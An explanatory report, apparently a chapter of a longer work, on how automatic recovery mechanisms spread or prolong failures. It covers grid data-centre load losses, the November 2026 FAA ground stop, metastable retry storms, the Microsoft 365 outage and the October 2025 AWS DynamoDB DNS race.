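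At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then reconnected it in case the fault had cleared. This procedure, called automatic reclosing, is useful because many faults on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The controls allowed three attempts at each end of the line, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

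Data centres in the area had their own protection. Batteries or flywheels take over when the voltage dips, and many battery systems return to grid power almost immediately afterwards. Some data centres also count the dips, and typically, if there are three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until a person reconnects it. This rule protects the computers from a grid that appears unreliable.

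At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. No utility equipment disconnected any of this demand, and NERC found that the line's protection had worked properly throughout.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counting rule. The timing supports this. If the reclosing controls had stopped after their first attempt to reconnect the line, there would have been only two dips, and a typical counter would not have reached three. Each attempt to reconnect the one broken line caused another dip, which the counters treated as further evidence of an unstable grid.

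A sudden loss of demand upsets the balance between supply and demand as a failed power station does, but in the opposite direction. Grid planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale. Frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off voltage-support equipment. Neither change endangered the grid.

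A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line in Northern Virginia failed and data centres disconnected again. PJM reports that a first group of 2,970 megawatts left, which raised the voltage, and that the higher voltage then drove off another 1,099 megawatts. The second loss came from a strengthening feedback loop, although this one stopped after a single round. (The two figures add up to more than the total of about 3,800 megawatts that PJM gives, perhaps because some of the first group had already returned.)

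Engineers disagree about what needs to change. Shalin Savalia, who works on data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the 2024 loss came from two uncoordinated protection schemes. He wants data centres to give up counting rules that keep them off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reclosing practices. PJM committee chair Emanuel Bernabeu said that in the 2026 event, data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

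Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 event well. He treats the 2026 event as the same kind of failure, but PJM's account gives less support for that. PJM describes one fault that the equipment cleared normally, with no series of dips to count. Removing the counters might therefore have prevented most of the 2024 loss but done little in 2026. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such sites. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through a dip to follow in 2027.

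### The air traffic ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Radio and radar signals had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports.

MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* describes what the FAA knew within days of the ground stop. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's communications network, was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. Some of this traffic came from a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment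 about three weeks earlier. L3Harris blocked both sites, which stabilized the network. The FAA turned off a broadcasting function on the two routers involved (devices that direct data through a network) and on about 60 similar ones. Airlines and other operators cancelled some 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers", made worse by the change from copper to fibre, which had set off a flood of messages. The FAA had not independently confirmed this when KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says* reported it.

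The next day, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, instead emphasized improper configuration and a bad installation in remarks to a House subcommittee, FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports. He cited a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating. A technician had tried and failed to install the Arkansas router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, and this started a cascade on the backup copper line that flooded the network.

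At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy rejected the idea that the older Cisco routers could not work with the new ones from Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). *Hindustan Times' Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Cisco, in its own post-mortem, also considered them compatible if the installer integrates them properly. Cisco said L3Harris had placed Juniper routers with a broadcasting feature switched on at the edge of the network, although such routers belong nearer its centre. HPE said its device had performed as L3Harris configured it. Both Cisco and HPE place the main fault outside their own products, and the FAA, which helps to test new equipment and was asking Congress for $50 billion, also had interests of its own.

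WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* reports that L3Harris had installed the same Juniper devices on the network at least 68 times without any problems, so something besides the incompatibility between the two types of router must have contributed to the November failure. The faulty fibre line Bedford cited is a plausible candidate. If he is right, the failure required the new router, its broadcasting function, a faulty main line and older routers that could not handle the flood. A test that connected the two makes over a sound line might well have revealed no problem.

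The events in Amarillo remain the least explained part of this account. The equipment there had been in place for three weeks, and a faulty line in Arkansas does not obviously explain why a router in Texas was also involved. Duffy said in November that the work in El Dorado appeared to have triggered the trouble in Amarillo, but how it did so is still unclear. At the Senate hearing he accused L3Harris of withholding its logs, which the company denied, and he asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

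Cisco said L3Harris's delay in detecting the instability had prolonged the disruption. Hours passed before an FAA employee helped locate the apparent source. A router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had also disrupted air traffic in November 2009, and the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

It is unclear whose software will change. L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a modification. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV identifies this as the maker of the new routers, but the Wall Street Journal's sources say it was Cisco. Changing the Juniper routers could stop this kind of flood at its source, while changing the Cisco routers might help the older equipment withstand a flood from any device.

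## Recovery mechanisms that spread or prolong a failure

Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler because restarting a stopped program is usually the right repair. Large systems contain many such automatic repairs, and three are especially common. In a retry, a program that gets no answer sends its request again. In failover, a service moves to a backup system when its usual one has trouble. In load redistribution, a traffic manager stops sending work to a failed server and divides that work among the others.

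All three mechanisms rely on spare capacity, which is usually plentiful because most faults are small compared with the system around them. When capacity is already short, they add work to machines that can't finish the work they have.

### How a repair adds to the load

Suppose a web application loses one query in a hundred to brief, random network faults. Retrying each failed query once cuts the failure rate to about one in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01) and adds only 1 percent to the traffic. But if every query fails because the database is overloaded, the same rule sends every query twice and doubles the load.

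Retries multiply when several layers of a system make them. If a phone app, a web server and a database client each make up to three attempts, one tap can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries, even though each layer's limit is modest.

In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker, an engineer who has worked on several of AWS's main services, observes that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that watches this number may believe it is improving the system. The same change can turn a small outage into a sudden storm of retries, a harm that engineers don't see in an ordinary week.

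Redistribution has a similar limit. If ten servers are each 80 percent busy and one fails, the other nine run at 89 percent. If two fail, the remaining eight run at exactly 100 percent. A third failure leaves seven servers with 114 percent of the work they can do. In general, if each server was using a share u of its capacity and a fraction f of the servers fails, the load on each survivor is

u / (1 − f).

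If overload makes a server stop responding, the traffic manager removes that server too and divides its work among even fewer machines. This is a cascading failure, in which each failed part makes others more likely to fail.

### A database that stays down

A failure can spread in a cascade, but it can also persist without spreading. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for failures that outlast their trigger. A distributed system is software that runs on many networked machines. The paper's examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

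Suppose that a database can answer 300 queries a second and that users of a web application generate 280 new queries a second. If the application gets no answer to a query within one second, it retries the query once. A network fault then holds up all traffic to the database for ten seconds. When the fault ends, the 2,800 queries that users generated during it arrive at once, along with retries of nearly all of them. The database needs about 18 seconds to work through this backlog of over 5,000 queries.

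New queries have to wait behind it. The application times out after a second and sends each query again, so 560 queries now arrive every second. The database answers 300 of them, so the backlog grows by 260 a second. By the time the database reaches a query, the application has already timed out. The database's throughput, the total work it completes, is at its maximum, but its goodput, the part of that work that is still useful, is close to zero.

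The network now works again, and users are sending no more queries than the database handled easily before the fault. The failure continues because late answers cause retries, which make further answers late. Without retries, the database would have cleared the 2,800 delayed queries in 140 seconds, using its spare capacity of 20 queries a second.

To see when the database can recover, let L be the number of new queries a second. While every query fails, the database receives 2L queries a second, so it can catch up only if

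2L < 300, which means L < 150.

Reducing new queries to 250 a second would not help, because retries would raise the load to 500, even though the database could handle 250 comfortably on a normal day. If operators turn away half the users, the remaining 140 new queries a second produce a load of 280, and the backlog shrinks by 20 a second. Once answers arrive within a second again, the retries stop and the operators can readmit everyone. Engineers call this deliberate refusal "load shedding".

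Recovery is much harder if the operators respond slowly. If they act one minute after the network fault ends, the backlog has reached about 21,000 queries and takes over 17 minutes to clear at that rate. Restarting the system and discarding the queue may well be quicker.

The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, the system can handle its load as long as nothing disturbs it. In the metastable failure state, it remains overloaded and does very little useful work. A trigger, such as the network fault, pushes a vulnerable system into the failed state. A sustaining effect, such as the retries, keeps it there. For the example database, the first two states look like this:

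| New queries a second | Load if every query fails once | State before any trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Stable |
| 140 | 280 | Stable |
| 200 | 400 | Vulnerable |
| 280 | 560 | Vulnerable |

A vulnerable system doesn't fail at every disturbance. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, with the outcome depending on the load and on the size and duration of the trigger. In the database example, a half-second network fault would delay 140 queries, and the database would answer them all before any reached the one-second limit. After hundreds of such harmless faults, a company could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its database recovers well.

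### Why companies run vulnerable systems

To handle 280 new queries a second in the stable state, the company in the example would need a database that could answer more than 560, over twice the capacity it uses on a normal day. Huang and colleagues observe that operators choose the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient.

They illustrate the choice with a cache like the one that Reddit lost. If a cache answers 90 percent of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity. The failure may then sustain itself, because an application that gives up before the database answers has nothing to put in the cache. The cache stays empty, and the next request goes to the database as well.

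In a small example, it is easy to calculate where the vulnerable state begins. In a large system, according to Huang and colleagues, engineers can only guess how much vulnerability they are accepting, because they cannot predict the effects of changes such as larger messages or a slowdown in another service. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) propose models for predicting these effects.

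### What published outages show

Bronson and colleagues said the pattern was common but gave no data on its frequency. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud companies and smaller organisations. They looked for a temporary trigger that started a process, and signs that the process kept the system in trouble after the trigger had gone. They identified 21 metastable failures, although their abstract gives 22. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure each had four. Huang and colleagues estimated that metastable failures caused at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade.

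About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty code or settings, or latent defects. Load spikes appeared in about 35 percent of the incidents, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. Retries were by far the most common sustaining effect, contributing to 11 of the 21 cases. In one of these, a 2013 Spotify outage, excessive logging of failures added to the load, much as the billing job's error messages did in the invented server example.

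Some sustaining effects reduce capacity instead of adding requests. Huang and colleagues describe one at Twitter that involved garbage collection, the process by which a program frees memory it no longer needs. Waiting requests take up memory, so the program spends more time collecting garbage. That leaves less time for answering requests, so more of them build up.

Recovery was often slow. Of the 18 incidents with a stated duration, seven lasted between 4 and 10 hours. An outage at IBM lasted over three days, and another incident ended in about ten minutes.

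These figures cover only failures serious enough for a company to publish a report. If an engineer ends a metastable failure in two minutes by restarting a server, the public will probably never hear of it, so typical failures could be much shorter than those in the sample. Many reports also lack detail, so Huang and colleagues used judgement to classify them and marked several cases as plausible but unclear. Retries may be overrepresented because they are well known and easy to recognise in a short description.

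Operators shed load directly in over 55 percent of the cases, but that figure is partly a result of the search method, because Huang and colleagues had treated heavy load shedding as a possible sign of a metastable failure when they chose the cases. The cases also can't be used to estimate how likely a particular system is to fail, because a collection of failures leaves out systems that use the same retry rules for years without trouble.

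### Components that unsettle one another

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues object that this way of classifying failures concentrates on symptoms, such as overload and slow responses. They formally distinguish a metastable fault from a metastable failure. The fault is a property of the design, and a system can contain it for years without failing. In a system with this fault, each component can stabilize itself after a shock, but doing so destabilizes another component, and these effects form a loop. A failure occurs when the components act in an order that makes the loop's destabilizing effects stronger than their ability to stabilize themselves.

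Farahbakhsh and colleagues' main example is a small simulation of a retry storm. A server can process 35 requests in each time step, and clients send it 30 new ones. The clients also repeat every unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The researchers ran the simulation with no surge in demand and with two different surges. After one surge, the system soon returned to normal. After the other, the number of unanswered requests kept growing even though new demand had fallen back to 30 per step.

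The arithmetic is similar to the database's. The server has spare capacity for five requests per step, but 200 overdue requests produce an average of 50 retries per step, ten times that capacity. Many of these retries are for requests the server has already answered, so it wastes part of its capacity just when demand is highest. The clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the longer queue further delays their answers.

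This analysis suggests having the server handle first attempts before retries. New requests need only 30 of its 35 units of capacity, so the server can then answer them promptly however many retries are waiting. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer this to making clients wait longer between retries, which also prevents the failure in their model but delays some answers.

The remedy requires a server that can tell a first attempt from a retry and can safely prioritize requests. Brooker, writing before this account, thought priorities were useful where possible, but that many systems have no clear order of importance, or have one that the business would not accept.

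Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a metastable failure at a large gaming platform, where the software that manages a group of servers made the number of active servers swing up and down. This did not look like an overload, and operators who watched only for slow responses might not have recognised it as the same kind of problem.

The formal account helps explain why each component can pass its own tests while the whole system remains at risk. There is less evidence so far that the method works in practice. That evidence comes from three case studies, one of them from an unpublished company report, and the method's designers call it a "modest first step" towards software that companies could use.

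### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, automatic recovery helped turn a latent defect at Microsoft into a worldwide outage. The defect was in a gateway, a group of servers that receives users' connections and passes them to the services behind it. This gateway served Exchange Online, Microsoft 365's email service, and many other services.

In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix on the gateway servers. The fix had a defect that could make tasks inside a server queue for the same shared resource, a problem known as lock contention. Under certain loads, this made the server stop responding. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the software, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) that the fix had run worldwide for over three months without causing trouble.

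Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*, the company usually tests on older, weaker machines to find out whether an update will break the weakest part of its network. Weaker machines are a sensible choice for most faults because they normally show problems first, but this defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, so testing on older ones helped to hide it.

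Three conditions then exposed the defect, and the first was itself a recovery mechanism. Microsoft has two gateway systems so that services can move between them when one has trouble. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, automatically moved to the gateway that Exchange Online was using. The move increased the load on that gateway and changed the kind of traffic it received. Over the next 15 hours, scattered servers failed, but Microsoft had little idea that a larger problem was developing.

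The second condition was that about 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was offline. If the load was evenly spread, each remaining server carried about 16 percent more (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). Lamanna said the gateway had enough spare capacity that this alone would have had no effect. The third condition was the daily peak in North American traffic.

Microsoft has given two explanations for the missing capacity. On 16 November Lamanna attributed it to "an unrelated issue from the previous day" and said that routine maintenance was due to return the servers to use. Four days later, in its more formal final report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the reduction to planned maintenance. The first explanation suggests an earlier fault and the second a choice by the company, but both may describe the same servers at different stages, if an earlier problem took them out of service and maintenance kept them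 out.

The outage began at 16:20 UTC, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). As servers stopped responding, the traffic management system automatically sent their users to healthy ones. Those servers had the same defect, and the extra load made it more likely to appear. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that the defect affected machines across the fleet in less than two hours and that more than 80 percent were unresponsive at the worst point. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received five times its normal share. El Cronista applies the 80 percent figure only to North America, but Lamanna did not limit it to any region.

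Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units so that a failure in one would not reach the rest. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed "due to a separate issue". Lamanna did not describe that issue, an important omission because the isolation was the main protection against a defect that testing had missed.

Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC that the main problem was the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic sent each returning server more connections than it could handle, causing it to fail again. The company's automated recovery processes were not designed for such a widespread failure. Engineers also tried removing recent updates, which had no effect because the defect was months old.

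They eventually wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They updated the servers in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time, probably because a single server would have failed under the waiting traffic. The first part of the gateway received the update by 07:20 UTC on 13 November. The disruption ended at 16:10 that day, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

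The effects reached people with no connection to the gateway. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that some staff used paper records. If the extra load on the gateway was the first-order consequence of the Teams failover, the first server failures were second-order, the overload of other servers third-order, the loss of email fourth-order and the disruption in hospitals fifth-order. The Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of about $7 billion, but any such total depends heavily on assumptions about how much work people later made up.

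Some recovery mechanisms did help. Teams, SharePoint and the Office apps could move off the failing gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online could not move, but its email was protected because the system stored undelivered messages and kept trying to send them. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, close to the original 24-hour retry limit. Microsoft extended that limit to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages.

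The outage partly fits the definition of a metastable failure. Returning servers still failed under the waiting traffic after Teams had left the gateway and the North American peak had passed. But the defect stayed on the servers until engineers removed it, and a metastable failure does not need a software defect. It is unclear whether Microsoft could have restored the gateway with the defect in place, by keeping users away and restarting all the servers together, though the gateway had run with the defect since the summer. Amazon's cloud had a clearer case of self-sustaining overload in October 2025, when a system that managed leases on its servers could not complete them before they timed out.

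### Whether the loop is the root cause

After an outage, engineers commonly look for a root cause, meaning what they should fix to prevent a repeat. In a passage Brooker quotes, Bronson and colleagues apply the term to "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger". They do so because many triggers can lead to the same failure, so a company that removes one is still exposed to the others. Brooker agrees and says the point is not controversial.

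Two AWS outages in the sample that Huang and colleagues collected support this view. A change to network settings started one in April 2011, and a power loss started the other in June 2014, but retries sustained both. Better checks on network changes would not have helped with the power loss. The same type of repair to retries would have been relevant to both outages, although one repair might not have been enough because they affected different services.

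The argument is weaker as a claim about causes. The example database failed because of a network fault, a retry rule and a load above 150 new queries a second, and removing any one of these would have prevented the failure. One could fairly call the lack of spare capacity the root cause. Farahbakhsh and colleagues would add the order in which the server handles requests to the list of causes, since they argue that a retry loop is not the whole cause even of a retry storm.

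The choice therefore depends on which condition a company can change most cheaply and with the widest benefit. No company can prevent every network fault, and doubling a database's capacity is expensive. Changing a retry rule may take a few lines of code and protects against many triggers. So the loop is usually the best place to start, even though it is no more a cause than the other conditions.

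Microsoft's final report on its outage says that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the peak load were together within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. That is probably true, and removing the defect did end the outage. But the defect explains the failure of individual servers much better than the loss of 80 percent of them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to make its failure zones smaller and to change how it distributes traffic and how Teams responds to a failure. These measures would limit the damage from a completely different defect, so Microsoft's repairs are closer to the argument of Bronson and colleagues than its diagnosis is.

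Microsoft can't simply switch off the redirection that spread the failure. Lamanna says that redirection happens often and normally keeps services available when hardware or software fails. The system that redirects users may not be able to distinguish a server that stopped because of a broken part from one that stopped because of too much traffic. If traffic was the cause, redirecting users can bring down the next server.

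## One fault traced through Amazon's cloud, October 2025

A year before Microsoft's outage, which spread among servers that ran the same code, an outage in Amazon's cloud spread between systems that did quite different jobs. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives clock times for almost every step. The outage began in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended, by AWS's count, at 2:20 p.m. the next day. The original fault was in DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and uses in many of its own services. Staff had restored the database's addresses by 2:25 a.m., less than a fifth of the way through the outage.

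### The Planner and the three Enactors

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. In each region, the name leads to hundreds of load balancers, which divide requests among the database's servers. The load balancers' capacity changes constantly, so AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date.

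One component, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. Another component, the DNS Enactor, enters the latest plan in Route 53, AWS's directory service. Three Enactors do this in separate groups of data centres, so the work can continue if one group fails.

DynamoDB has several names in each region, including one for the newer IPv6 addresses and one for connections that meet a US government encryption standard. An Enactor updates these names one at a time. Before each update it must take a lock, which prevents other Enactors from changing the name at the same time. If another Enactor holds the lock, it waits and tries again.

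In a conference talk, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained why the team used locks; Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-made transcript of it. Howard said the Enactors could safely have worked at the same time, but engineers found the system easier to reason about when changes happened one at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors had to keep working when DynamoDB was down, so his team stored the locks in Route 53 itself.

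### How the addresses disappeared

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one in use. At the time of the outage, it checked only once at the start, rather than for each name. An Enactor usually finished so quickly that the result was still correct at the end.

Shortly before 11:48 p.m., one Enactor fell far behind. Each of the three would normally lose the competition for a lock about equally often, but this one lost several times in a row and waited after each attempt. The sequence below uses plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration:

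1. The slow Enactor checks plan 110, finds it newer than the plan in use, and begins to apply it.
2. While it waits for locks, the Planner writes many more plans. A faster Enactor applies plan 145 to every name.
3. The faster Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
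5. The clean-up deletes plan 110, which leaves the name with no addresses.

The team knew that an older plan could briefly replace a newer one, but regarded this as harmless because the next update would correct it. Deleting very old plans kept Route 53 from running out of room for records, and it also seemed harmless because none of those plans should have been in use. Both beliefs were reasonable as long as no Enactor fell very far behind.

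Two engineers outside AWS reproduced the fault with model checkers, programs that work through every order in which the steps of a design can occur. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used one Planner and two Enactors. In the failure his checker found, the faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began cleaning up, deleting plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then installed plan 3, and the faster one resumed its clean-up and deleted that plan too. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on his model. The failure could not occur when this second model treated an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, but it appeared when the model split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Younas had no access to AWS's internal design and already knew what had gone wrong, so these models mainly confirm that the published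 explanation is logically possible.

They are less reliable on why AWS built the system this way. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* attributes the separate steps to a desire for speed, but Howard said his team did not much care how many updates the system could complete, because only one Enactor needed to make progress. The team had rejected a single lock across all the names because it would have complicated the system.

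Gupta (2025) is more critical in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, blaming the assumption that a program will run fast enough to make control over simultaneous work unnecessary. This fairly describes the one-time check, but not the whole design, which did have locks. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design did not contain the race, which small code changes had introduced later. A model made at the design stage would therefore not have caught it, as Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out.

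### Why the automation could not repair the record

The Planner was still producing good plans, and the Enactors were still making attempts to apply them. Howard said the outage would have been large but short if one of these attempts had succeeded.

The rollback record, a feature meant for emergencies, prevented this. Whenever an Enactor installed a plan, it also updated this record to point to the plan previously in use, so that staff could quickly return to it. Both changes belonged to one transaction, so Route 53 had to accept both or neither. Because the previous plan had been deleted, the Enactor had nothing to put in the rollback record, and its code could not handle this. The whole transaction failed, and so did every later attempt by any Enactor.

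Surfing Complexity counts five of AWS's reliability mechanisms in this failure: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Removing any one of them might have prevented this outage, but would have left DynamoDB exposed to the problems that mechanism was meant to prevent. For example, a single Enactor would have had no other Enactor to race with, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

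Howard also identified the number of plans as a less obvious contributor. Most came from routine changes in capacity or traffic, which could have taken hours without causing trouble. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor would not have fallen so many versions behind, and he thought the defect would never have been discovered.

### Seven orders of consequence

The table shows one path from the clean-up to people outside AWS. As with the log files, each new component or group of people counts as a new order, so two stages in the same component share a number. All times are Pacific.

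| Order | Time | What happened | Which automation acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's regional name lost all its addresses | An Enactor's clean-up |
| 2 | 11:48 p.m. to 2:24 a.m. | Leases on physical servers expired | The lease manager's time limits |
| 2 | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Renewing the leases overwhelmed the lease manager | Lease renewal and repeated attempts |
| 3 | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | A backlog delayed network settings for new machines | Network Manager |
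| 4 | From 5:30 a.m. | Health checks alternated between pass and fail | The load balancers' health-check system |
| 5 | Until 9:36 a.m. | Load balancers lost working capacity | Automatic removal and failover |
| 6 | From 7:04 a.m. | Services that had recovered failed again | Automatic termination of machines, among others |
| 7 | 7:04 a.m. to 1:20 p.m. | Callers to some businesses heard busy tones or silence | Call handling in Amazon Connect |

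EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a lease manager to track its many physical servers. The manager has to check each server every few minutes to keep its lease, and the checks depend on the database DynamoDB. When DynamoDB became unreachable, the checks failed and leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but a server without a lease cannot accept new virtual machines. After DynamoDB returned, customers therefore got "insufficient capacity" errors even though the servers were still there.

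At 2:25 a.m. the lease manager could use DynamoDB again and tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure put another attempt in the queue. If the manager can complete r leases a second and an attempt expires after T seconds, it can complete at most

r × T

of the attempts that arrive together. With invented figures of 50 a second and 120 seconds, that makes 6,000. The manager could easily handle ordinary renewals, which are spread over time, but if 30,000 servers needed leases at once, four-fifths of the first attempts would expire. In Payette (2025), *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, Aleksey Charapko, who studies metastable failures, suspects that the outage was at least partly one of them.

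**Network settings.** By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease, and customers could start new virtual machines again. A system called Network Manager sends each new machine the settings it needs to communicate. It now also had to process changes that had built up overnight, including those for machines that had shut down. By 6:21 a.m. it was running late, so new machines started but could not yet reach the network.

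**Health checks.** AWS's Network Load Balancer uses a separate system to test whether its own machines and the customers' servers behind them are working. This system brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed on healthy load balancer machines and customer servers. The automation removed these from DNS, then put them back when the next check passed.

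This switching added to the health-check system's load and slowed it down. The late checks triggered automatic failover, which stops a load balancer from using an entire zone (a separate group of data centres). Applications whose remaining zones had too little spare capacity started refusing connections.

Two services recovered and then had new problems. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, had mostly recovered by 2:24 a.m. and had cleared its delayed work by 6:00. At 7:04 a.m. the failed health checks caused an automated system to terminate machines that Lambda needed. EC2 still had trouble starting replacements, so Lambda ran short of capacity. The Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials to programs, recovered at 1:19 a.m. but began failing again at 8:31.

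Amazon Connect, which businesses use to run call centres, also failed again at 7:04 a.m. AWS attributes this to both the load balancers and Lambda. Connect's failure is sixth-order by one route and seventh-order by the other, so the callers' trouble would be eighth-order by the longer route. Lambda's failure depended on two branches of the chain at once, since the lost machines would have mattered much less if EC2 had been able to replace them.

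### Effects on other branches

The fault also affected services and regions that had no fault of their own. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, so the affected customers' systems stayed unavailable, stuck partway through the replacement. Staff finished restoring these systems at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the clean-up. For about an hour and a half on the first night, some Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries, because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia.

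AWS's support site failed over to another region, as its designers intended. They had also built it to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond. This time the system responded with invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate customers, who could not open a support case about the outage until 2:40 a.m.

The failures also affected consumer products and services outside AWS. Venmo payments were not completing, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) lists the language-learning app Duolingo among the affected services, and Gupta mentions smart beds that would not work at night.

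### How staff stopped it

Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the missing DNS addresses as the source. Howard's team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but finding it took 15 minutes. The DNS records had long random identifiers, which suited the software but were hard for tired people to compare. Many of the team's recovery tools relied on the Enactor, the component that had stopped working, so the engineers repaired some of these tools before restoring the addresses by hand.

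Even then, some customers had to wait until 2:40 a.m. because caches had stored the empty DNS answer.

At several later stages, engineers restored service by restricting automation or switching it off. They had no established procedure for recovering the lease manager, and they tried several remedies before one worked. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines in the lease system, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. At 9:36 a.m. they switched off the load balancers' automatic failover, and the working capacity returned. They also slowed Lambda's less urgent tasks so that requests from waiting users could go first.

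Meanwhile, the engineers had been disabling the Planner and Enactors worldwide, and they finished at 5:38 a.m. They knew a race had caused the failure but not exactly how the race worked, and the same software ran in every region. Switching it off froze the existing addresses. AWS could no longer add database capacity automatically, but it normally arranges this weeks or months ahead, so a pause of several days was acceptable. By 28 October, AWS was running a corrected version everywhere.

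The other restrictions did more harm. Even after new virtual machines could start again, many customers still received "request limit exceeded" errors because of the limits that had helped EC2 recover. Engineers began relaxing those limits at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m. Failover stayed off for four and a half hours, during which a real zone failure would probably have needed a manual response. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity failover can remove, among other safeguards.

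### What the operator's account leaves out

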